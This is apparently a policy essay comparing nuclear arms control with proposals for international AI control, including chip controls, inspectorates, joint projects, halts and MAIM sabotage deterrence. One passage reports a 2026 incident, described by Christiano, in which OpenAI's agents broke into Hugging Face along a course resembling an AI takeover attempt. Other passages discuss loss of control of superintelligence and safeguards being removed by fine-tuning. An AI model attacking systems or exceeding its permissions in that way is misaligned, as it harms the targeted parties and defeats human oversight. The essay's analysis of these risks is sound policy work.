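Better algorithms are a more serious problem for controlling AI through chips. Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, but nothing similar fixes the compute needed for a dangerous model. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After five years, a treaty that still limited training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that need 32 times that much today. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Chip controls may therefore give governments time to reach an agreement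 but not be enough to sustain it permanently.

The comparison is weakest on copying. A state that steals a model's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas stealing a warhead yields only one warhead. Klyman and Piliero note that foreign intelligence agencies can notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex infrastructure needed for fission with the cheap spread of AI models after their release. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards cheaply by training it a little more on dangerous data.

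An international monopoly on AI would need almost perfect security, because models are easy to copy and a single leak could end it. But easy copying also weakens the case for refusing to share. If a rival is likely to steal a model within months, a government gains less by keeping that rival out of a joint laboratory.

Seismologists can detect a nuclear test from another continent, but a training run produces no such signal. Hatz reports that Baker is more hopeful and thinks states could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focused on chips and prepared the methods early. Hatz notes, however, that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

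AI is easier to observe than nuclear weapons in one respect, because foreign governments can test a model when a company sells access to it. No state allows such tests of its warheads. But governments learn nothing from these tests about models a company keeps for itself, so as secrecy increases, AI is losing one of its few advantages for verification.

### Civilian value

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, while companies and governments can use AI in almost every kind of work. The economic value of atomic energy was unclear in the 1940s, so governments discussing international control would have given up uncertain future profits, whereas governments today can see how much money AI companies make.

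Nuclear technology also has a clearer line between peaceful and military use than AI does. Klyman and Piliero describe US agreements with nearly 50 countries, which can receive reactor fuel but promise not to enrich uranium themselves. A country can run its power stations without making bomb material. AI has no comparable line, since the same model can serve both purposes.

AI's high civilian value means that a ban would sacrifice more, but it also gives the leading countries more to offer. Under the NPT, states without the bomb accepted inspections partly in return for civilian nuclear technology. A country with no frontier laboratory might accept much stricter rules in exchange for reliable access to the best models. That offer would have less effect on the United States or China, which already build their own.

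### Demonstrated danger

Everyone could see what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and Hatz lists the lack of agreement about AI's dangers among the usual objections to an "IAEA for AI".

The incidents of 2026 have changed this somewhat. Christiano (2026) argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. He says that, unlike in a takeover attempt, the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano used to lead safety work at the US government's AI testing centre and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he has relevant experience and no obvious motive to exaggerate OpenAI's failures.

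But those two missing elements are a large part of what makes a takeover dangerous. The incident shows that agents can cooperate in an attack nobody asked for, but not that they could defeat a government. A sceptical official could reasonably see the incident as a serious computer security failure.

Voters seem worried about AI. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that almost 80% of Republicans agree. But supporting domestic rules does not mean they would support sharing research with China, and in 1945 most Americans did not want to share the "atomic secret."

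A frightening demonstration can also make states want the technology more. Stalin ordered his crash atomic programme in the month Hiroshima was bombed, because the attack had shown the weapon's power over an enemy as well as its danger. An accident in which an AI system harmed its own developer would be a better argument for control, since it would show a weakness in the technology rather than an advantage for its owner.

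### Accidents that harm the builder

A reactor accident can kill people and contaminate land, and its owner usually suffers first. But a reactor or a bomb cannot copy itself, deceive its operators or resist being switched off. Rendall and colleagues warn that if a state lost control of superintelligence, both it and its enemies could lose everything.

This is the difference that most favours control of AI, because it gives rivals a reason to want each other's systems to be safe. Cold War rivals had a weaker reason of this kind. Klyman and Piliero say the United States shared the technology of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Some American officials have looked for an equivalent for AI.

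It may be difficult to find an AI equivalent of the locks on nuclear warheads, which do not make the warheads more powerful. A method that made AI agents reliably follow orders would also make them more useful to an army. Hatz describes research by Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that countries need more trust to share complex safety technology because sharing it risks exposing sensitive information.

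Leaders also have to believe in the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe note that accident risks from AI are subtler than those from nuclear weapons and depend more on theory. Rendall and colleagues fear that early success in making AI safe could cause complacency, just as decades without a nuclear war have made people complacent about deterrence.

### Does the value of AI level off?

Once a state can retaliate after a surprise attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security. Suppose a state expects 20% of its warheads to survive an attack and wants 100 left to strike back. It needs 500 warheads, and another 500 would add little. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the benefit of more nuclear weapons levels off in this way, but that AI had no obvious plateau when they wrote.

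Beyond a certain number, extra nuclear weapons add little to a country's security. The United States and the Soviet Union still built far more, but they could later accept limits without losing much security. A government has no similar stopping point in AI, because better models can keep helping its scientists, companies and spies.

A related difference, according to AI Frontiers, is that even one old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The article treats this as a reason to reject nuclear-style controls, but the difference could make some limits easier to keep. A state that hides a slightly oversized training run gains a slightly better model, which matters much less than a hidden bomb. This would not hold if a small step led to superintelligence and a lasting advantage, which the article accepts is possible.

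The military advantage from AI might still plateau. If nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence, as James Fearon expects, no lead in AI would let a state safely dominate a nuclear power. Two specialists interviewed in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* also think deterrence will probably survive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent supporter of racing, disagrees. He imagines superintelligent systems finding an enemy's nuclear weapons and disabling them with billions of tiny drones. The Institute for Law & AI considers this possible but is unsure.

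Few people are qualified to settle the matter because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, AI experts are not experts on deterrence and nuclear experts do not always keep up with AI. Even if deterrence survives, the United States and China would still compete for AI's economic value and for smaller military advantages.

### "States controlled nuclear weapons, so they can control AI"

Much of the writing Hatz reviews uses nuclear history without claiming that AI is closely similar. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite the plans of 1946 to show that serious officials once considered equally radical ideas. None of this shows that any arrangement would work for AI. To get from nuclear success to AI success, an argument needs three premises:

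1. States achieved the kind of control over nuclear weapons that they now want over AI.
2. Their agreements caused much of that success.
3. The conditions that made the agreements work also exist for AI.

Nuclear history offers a precedent for some proposals to control AI but not others. States have limited the number of nuclear weapons and slowed their spread, which supports limits on AI that inspectors can verify. They have never placed a working weapons programme under an international body, so there is no successful nuclear example of a monopoly like MAGIC.

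The second premise is partly true. The NPT helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but so did American alliances and pressure, and some countries did not want a bomb.

The third is the weakest because, although concentrated chip production resembles the nuclear bottlenecks, models are easier to copy and have far more civilian uses. Hatz also reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

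The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima. AI improves every few months, so 23 years would be a very long delay. The treaty also let five countries keep their weapons, and an equivalent for AI would leave the United States and China free to compete with each other. Nuclear history suggests at most that states could slow the spread of dangerous AI while chips remain scarce, if the two leading powers both wanted to.

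### "The Baruch Plan failed, so AI control must fail"

This argument would be valid if the causes of the 1946 failure still existed, were enough to prevent agreement, and affected every form of control. Some of those causes still exist.

| Obstacle in 1946 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The United States expected a long monopoly | Chinese models are only months behind |
| Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb | China competes hard, but not clearly for superintelligence |
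| No order of concessions was safe for both sides | Largely unsolved |
| Neither government feared an arms race enough | Both express concern, but have accepted few limits |

The first obstacle, American confidence in a long lead, has changed most. In 1948 General Groves still compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Today American officials can test Chinese models and see that the American lead is short. That should make waiting less attractive, although some respond by trying to lengthen the lead.

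The third obstacle remains serious. A proposal that asked China to disclose its data centres while the United States kept its lead and its influence over chip supplies would look much like Baruch's. Boudreaux and colleagues warn that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage.

Even if all four obstacles remained, a single failure would not show that control must fail. A simple statistical rule from Laplace, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, gives a one-in-three chance of success after one failed attempt. This figure illustrates how little one case can prove and is not a forecast for AI. The Baruch Plan was also the most ambitious kind of control, so its failure is mainly evidence against an international monopoly. States that rejected the plan later accepted inspections, limits on missiles and shared laboratories.

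## Which proposals for shared research or limits try to meet the security objection?

Most current proposals are less ambitious than the plan the Soviet Union rejected in 1946, and several address the security objection directly. Some would limit sharing to research that seems harmless, or to allies. Others would open each state's work to inspectors, or stop the most dangerous work everywhere. A few strategists think threats of sabotage could restrain the United States and China without any agreement.

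| Design | What members give up | How it keeps rivals from gaining | What happens on breakout | Who has reason to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety research | Secrecy about tests and safeguards | Capability research stays at home | Little changes | Almost every state |
| US-led allied project | Money, chips and some control | Excludes China | Allies lose access, or the US loses suppliers | US allies |
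| Middle-power laboratory | Money and staff | Excludes the US and China | The leaver takes knowledge home | States without leading AI companies |
| Inspectorate | Freedom to train models in secret | Inspectors see as little as possible | Members stop selling chips to the violator | States that fear a rival's secret work |
| International monopoly | National frontier programmes | Only the joint body has the best models | The race restarts | States with no programme to close |
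| Verified halt | Work towards superintelligence | Every state stops | A secret project may win | Governments that most fear losing control |
| Threat of sabotage | Nothing on paper | Rivals disable dangerous projects | Sabotage, perhaps war | No state has to join |

### Sharing only safety research

The least demanding option is for states to share methods of testing AI, controlling it and checking compliance with agreements, but keep their research on more capable models to themselves. Belfield suggests that national AI safety institutes could divide the work, for example with one studying the inner workings of models and another testing whether they help people make biological weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even an American government project to build AGI should develop verification technology and work with other countries on standards for it.

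A state that left such an arrangement would take little of military value with it. Even rivals have some reason to join, since each is safer if the other's systems stay under control.

However, safety research can also make AI more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT.

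Some safety research is much easier to share than the rest. Tamper-proof power meters for data centres and tests for dangerous biological knowledge do nothing to improve a model. Methods for controlling AI agents would help a rival's army most, but they may also do the most to prevent a disaster. Governments that share only harmless research could therefore leave out the most important work.

Forethought, a research organisation, instead proposes that international projects limit only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. Forethought is uncertain whether this is technically feasible. The proposal would also leave part of the security objection unanswered, because a government can use good forecasts to plan a war.

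### An allied project and control over chips

Belfield thinks a joint frontier project between the United States and China is neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has much more military value than the physics research at CERN. He bases his proposed US-led allied project on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 aircraft. Countries joined that programme at one of three levels, which determined how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft.

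In the AI version, the United States would probably consult its partners and then make the decisions itself. The data centres would be on American soil, protected by American security agencies. Partners could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold a copy of the weights. Local copies would make the partners less dependent on the United States, but would also give spies more places to steal the weights from.

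Belfield ranks this project against a purely American one and the present system of private companies. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, second for security, behind the American project, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements.

A Secure Chips Agreement would support the project. Its members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that followed the rules of an international AI agency. They would begin with a registry of who owns each chip, for which Belfield thinks reports from six companies could be enough. Audits would follow, and later generations of chips could have built-in controls:

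- **Location checks.** A computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 300 km away.
- **Connection limits.** The buyer cannot link enough chips together for a frontier training run.
- **Remote enforcement.** The chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a signed permission.
- **Shared approval.** A large training run starts only when every party has agreed to it.

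Remote enforcement would be a strong defence against breakout, because a state that left the agreement could lose the use of chips it already had. It would also create a new security problem, since a government whose companies and armed forces relied on such chips would have to trust whoever could switch them off. China would have good reason to refuse them and make its own, which the registry would not cover.

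Without an off switch, the agreement would punish violators slowly. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. But a state that broke the rules might finish a dangerous training run before its chips became outdated.

The main worry about the allied project is that excluding China would speed up the race. Belfield answers that the allies' combined lead would give them time to make their systems safe. Belfield also argues that a project with many governments could hardly plan a surprise attack in secret, and that it could reassure China by sharing edited test results. The Secure Chips Agreement would also let China regain access to chips by accepting the rules, which American export controls do not.

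The first answer is the weakest because it considers only the leader's incentives. A follower far behind may decide that cutting corners is its only chance of winning, as in the outcome Roussel and colleagues call subversion. Belfield writes that a rival that cannot win the race can only accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten. Yet his plan leaves agreements with adversaries until its fifth and last phase, by which time China could have spent years on threats and countermeasures. An early offer of chips in return for inspections would reduce this danger, but American officials would have to make it while still tightening controls on China.

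### Why middle powers gain from pooling

Middle powers such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea have money and skilled researchers but far less frontier AI than the United States or China. Pooling these resources could give them a frontier project that none can afford alone. Suppose the project costs €300 billion, and secure access to its models is worth €80 billion to each of six countries. No country would build it alone, but if the six split the cost equally, each would pay €50 billion for a net gain of €30 billion.

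If the United States joined as a seventh member, each share would fall to about €43 billion. But the United States already has such models, so it would get little new for its money and lose its advantage over the other six. Middle powers also have less to fear from each other's progress than the two leaders do. The American order that shut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave middle powers another reason to want a laboratory of their own.

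Belfield describes a possible joint project without the United States. The Netherlands and East Asian countries would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain, Britain and Canada would contribute researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia would supply cheap energy. In 2024, the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals inspired by CERN to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A middle-power laboratory with €100 billion would probably have to stay some way behind the frontier or specialise.

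The laboratory would also have to choose between openness and secrecy. If it published its results, as CERN does, the United States and China could use them without paying. If it kept them secret, it would have to protect itself against state spies, which Belfield thinks no AI company can yet do. Many good researchers would rather work elsewhere than accept the security measures he describes at government sites, which can include windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, limits on foreign travel, and questions about their finances and private lives.

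The most likely form of breakout is a member of the laboratory accepting a better offer from the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could replace that protection. The United States could also withhold American-designed chips. The members could withhold chip-making equipment in return, but this would slow the United States relative to China, which most of them would not want.

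Belfield therefore considers the laboratory a second-best option, whose main use may be to win its members a better place in an American project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a similar tactic, in which other democracies would form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States together. They could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that challenged Boeing. Forethought thinks the threat might work even if it were not very credible, because the coalition would be asking for so little.

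### An inspectorate for AI

An "IAEA for AI" would leave each state's research where it is. Belfield wants its inspections to develop gradually. Staff would first compare companies' promises with what they published, then try remote checks on chips, and only later visit data centres. He points out that the IAEA agreed its model for comprehensive inspections thirteen years after its founding. AI improves much faster than nuclear technology did, so an agency that took as long would spend its early years checking little of importance.

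Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, citing hostility between the United States and China, China's objections to American chip controls, and the fear of Chinese espionage. This arrangement would protect the allies' secrets, but the United States would learn nothing from it about China, the rival it worries about most.

Belfield discusses a 2023 proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international body that would certify countries instead of individual companies and data centres. International aviation works similarly. Each government supervises its own airlines, and an international organisation checks how well it does so. China could accept this more easily because foreigners would see less of its laboratories. But the United States would have to trust Chinese officials to inspect Chinese companies, and the two governments lack that trust.

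Companies have a reason to support an inspectorate, since one set of international rules would save them from repeating similar tests for a dozen governments, but they would worry about their trade secrets. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for that reason. Belfield suggests that inspectors visit only the largest data centres and check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

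Strong inspection rights can also go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. Publicly accusing a rival is a serious diplomatic step, and a government that does it has to expect an accusation in return.

### A monopoly that leaders might join

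A monopoly would stop members from competing with the joint laboratory, but the leading states would lose the most from it. *Taking control* combines MAGIC, the proposed world laboratory, with a worldwide limit on the compute used in training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts a treaty for such a limit, using principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. A treaty can set the limit precisely, but the United States and China still need a reason to accept it.

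Forethought proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the American-led satellite organisation founded in 1964. Its founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and pay one or more companies to build AGI, and eventually superintelligence.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing model weights, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States would have much more power than it would in MAGIC, but its partners would have some protection against an American dictatorship.

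Other safeguards address the possibility that the United States seizes the project once it has AGI. Half the data centres would be in other countries, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to off switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

Forethought accepts that splitting the weights may not be technically feasible. A more basic weakness is that a model normally has to be decrypted inside the chips while it runs. A government that controlled the building might find a way to copy the model then, or send soldiers to disable the off switches. The safeguards would make a seizure slower and more obvious, but might not prevent one.

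In return for accepting these limits, the United States would get help with the cost, first claim on advanced chips, and researchers who might refuse to join a purely American project. Forethought thinks the savings would matter most if American leaders expected AI to be about as important as electricity. If they expected an intelligence explosion, they would pay far more to control it. Other countries would then be more desperate, and might threaten to withhold chip-making machines or even attack data centres.

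China would get a much worse offer. It could buy into the project but would not be a founder. If it only stopped its own frontier training, it would receive cheap access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a small share of the equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Forethought would reserve 10% of the equity for all countries that stop, half divided equally and half by population. China's share would be about 0.9%.

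The promise about sovereignty would matter more to China than the money, but China could not be sure the founders would keep it. The founders could make it more credible by giving China an off switch and part of the weights. American officials would probably object that China could then stop the project during a crisis.

### Halting work on superintelligence

If every state stopped short of superintelligence, none would have to trust another to control it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, drafted an agreement for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI proposes the halt because, according to its *Summary* (2026), "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

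The agreement would limit the compute used in training, track AI chips and check how they are used. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, so that better algorithms and data do not undermine the compute limit. The ban might also cover research that would weaken inspections, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

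Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, industry and investors would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and governments might misuse their new powers. The United States would also give up its technological lead, since other countries could catch up to the limit while American companies had to stay below it. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous.

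MIRI's researchers believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that further progress in AI could weaken it. They also say states do not yet have the political will to adopt it. A government that shares MIRI's view of the danger has a strong reason to join, whether it is ahead or behind in AI. One that considers a catastrophe unlikely would see mostly the drawbacks.

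In *Idea*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes a much shorter interruption. Experts would use technical tests to decide when an intelligence explosion is about to begin. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and hold an international convention to write treaties on AI and the technologies it might produce. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

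The United States is about seven months ahead and would lose little of that lead in a month, so this is one of the easiest halts for it to accept. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say at the convention, and admits that followers could use the month to try to steal model weights. The bigger problem is again commitment, because the other countries could not enforce the treaties if the United States then became far more powerful. MacAskill replies that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a requirement to continue AI development through an international collaboration. Those guarantees would have to be in place before the balance of power changed, and one month is very little time to negotiate and build them.

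The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a longer delay called Plan A, in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project recommends this plan but does not predict it. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the two countries would first declare their compute and pause all new training while existing models kept running. After long negotiations, training would resume under "Total Research Transparency". Frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms, and each country would see the other's AI research.

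MIRI's agreement would have governments ban dangerous research, while Plan A would have them allow some of it but open it to everyone. Openness makes it harder for a state to gain a secret lead inside a declared laboratory. But a secret project elsewhere could copy the published methods and so need fewer chips and researchers. The short summary also warns that no pause can stop every secret project, and that the risk grows the longer the pause lasts.

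Plan A would also deter cheating by leaving each side able to destroy the other's computing capacity. It considers ways this could still fail. A leader might openly move ahead and dare other states to respond, or officials might approve a dangerous system because they underestimated the risk.

Plan A's critics concentrate on the politics. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China are those Washington is most likely to refuse, because they would give China American algorithms and time to catch up. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has detailed rules for making compute visible but no procedures for making decisions.

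Friedman's objection is strong, but its force depends on the size of the American lead. A lead of a few months, which spies may already be reducing, is less to give up than a lead of several years. The United States would also see Chinese research. American officials who expect the next few months of progress to be decisive would still refuse.

A slowdown would not stop the balance of power from changing, either. Rodriguez and Cox write that the economy would still roughly double every year under Plan A. If two countries started with economies of equal size, and one doubled every year while the other grew by 50%, the first would be more than four times as large as the second after five years. The slower country might then regret the agreement even if nobody had cheated.

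### Could threats of sabotage replace an agreement?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both a voluntary halt and a monopoly. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid, and that a treaty without verification or a threat of force would fail. They expect that if the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, China would attack the project before it was finished. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

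A state would first spy on its rival's project. If it saw a dangerous attempt at dominance, it could secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. It could then launch open cyber attacks on data centres or power plants, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think states would seldom need to go as far as bombing.

They also think the attacker has the advantage. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies could still recruit an insider, and saboteurs could strike during construction. Each state would therefore expect such a project to fail and would not start one. No state would have to sign anything or give up its research first, which is the main attraction for governments that distrust treaties.

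One difficulty is deciding when to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI systems that do AI research without human help. They distinguish this from today's use of AI to assist researchers, but a company could move gradually from one to the other inside a data centre that also served ordinary customers. They list defining thresholds among the hard, open-ended problems of deterrence. A rival may attack too late if the threshold is too high, while ordinary commercial AI becomes a target if it is too low.

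Timing makes this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of automated research that moves ten times as fast as today's. If a rival needed three months to notice the project, agree on a response and carry it out, the project would already have made what would be two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Copies of the model's weights might also survive an attack on one data centre.

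Sabotage is also a weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation because it usually destroys the project, not the country. Suppose a state would gain 100 from success and lose 20 from sabotage. It should go ahead unless the chance of sabotage is above about 83%. If the loss were 1,000, as it might be in a nuclear war, a chance of about 9% would be enough to deter it. Sabotage that fails to deter can still delay the project, and a rival can repeat it. But to match the threat of nuclear retaliation, states would have to threaten much more than data centres.

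Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough for secret sabotage to look like an ordinary fault. This lowers the risk of retaliation, but a government that thinks its engineers made a mistake will not be deterred from trying again. An open attack is a clearer warning but is more likely to start a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state hit by hidden cyber attacks could also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

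Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree on what each step of escalation means, put large data centres far from cities, and keep chips away from reckless governments and terrorists. They also propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that rivals can tell dangerous projects from consumer services. AI systems might one day do the inspecting.

These remedies would make MAIM safer, but most require cooperation. The United States and China would need a shared definition of a dangerous project, a way to inspect each other's data centres and some confidence that neither was secretly protecting its own. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a formal understanding against fortifying data centres, and compare it to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002 to build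 such defences.
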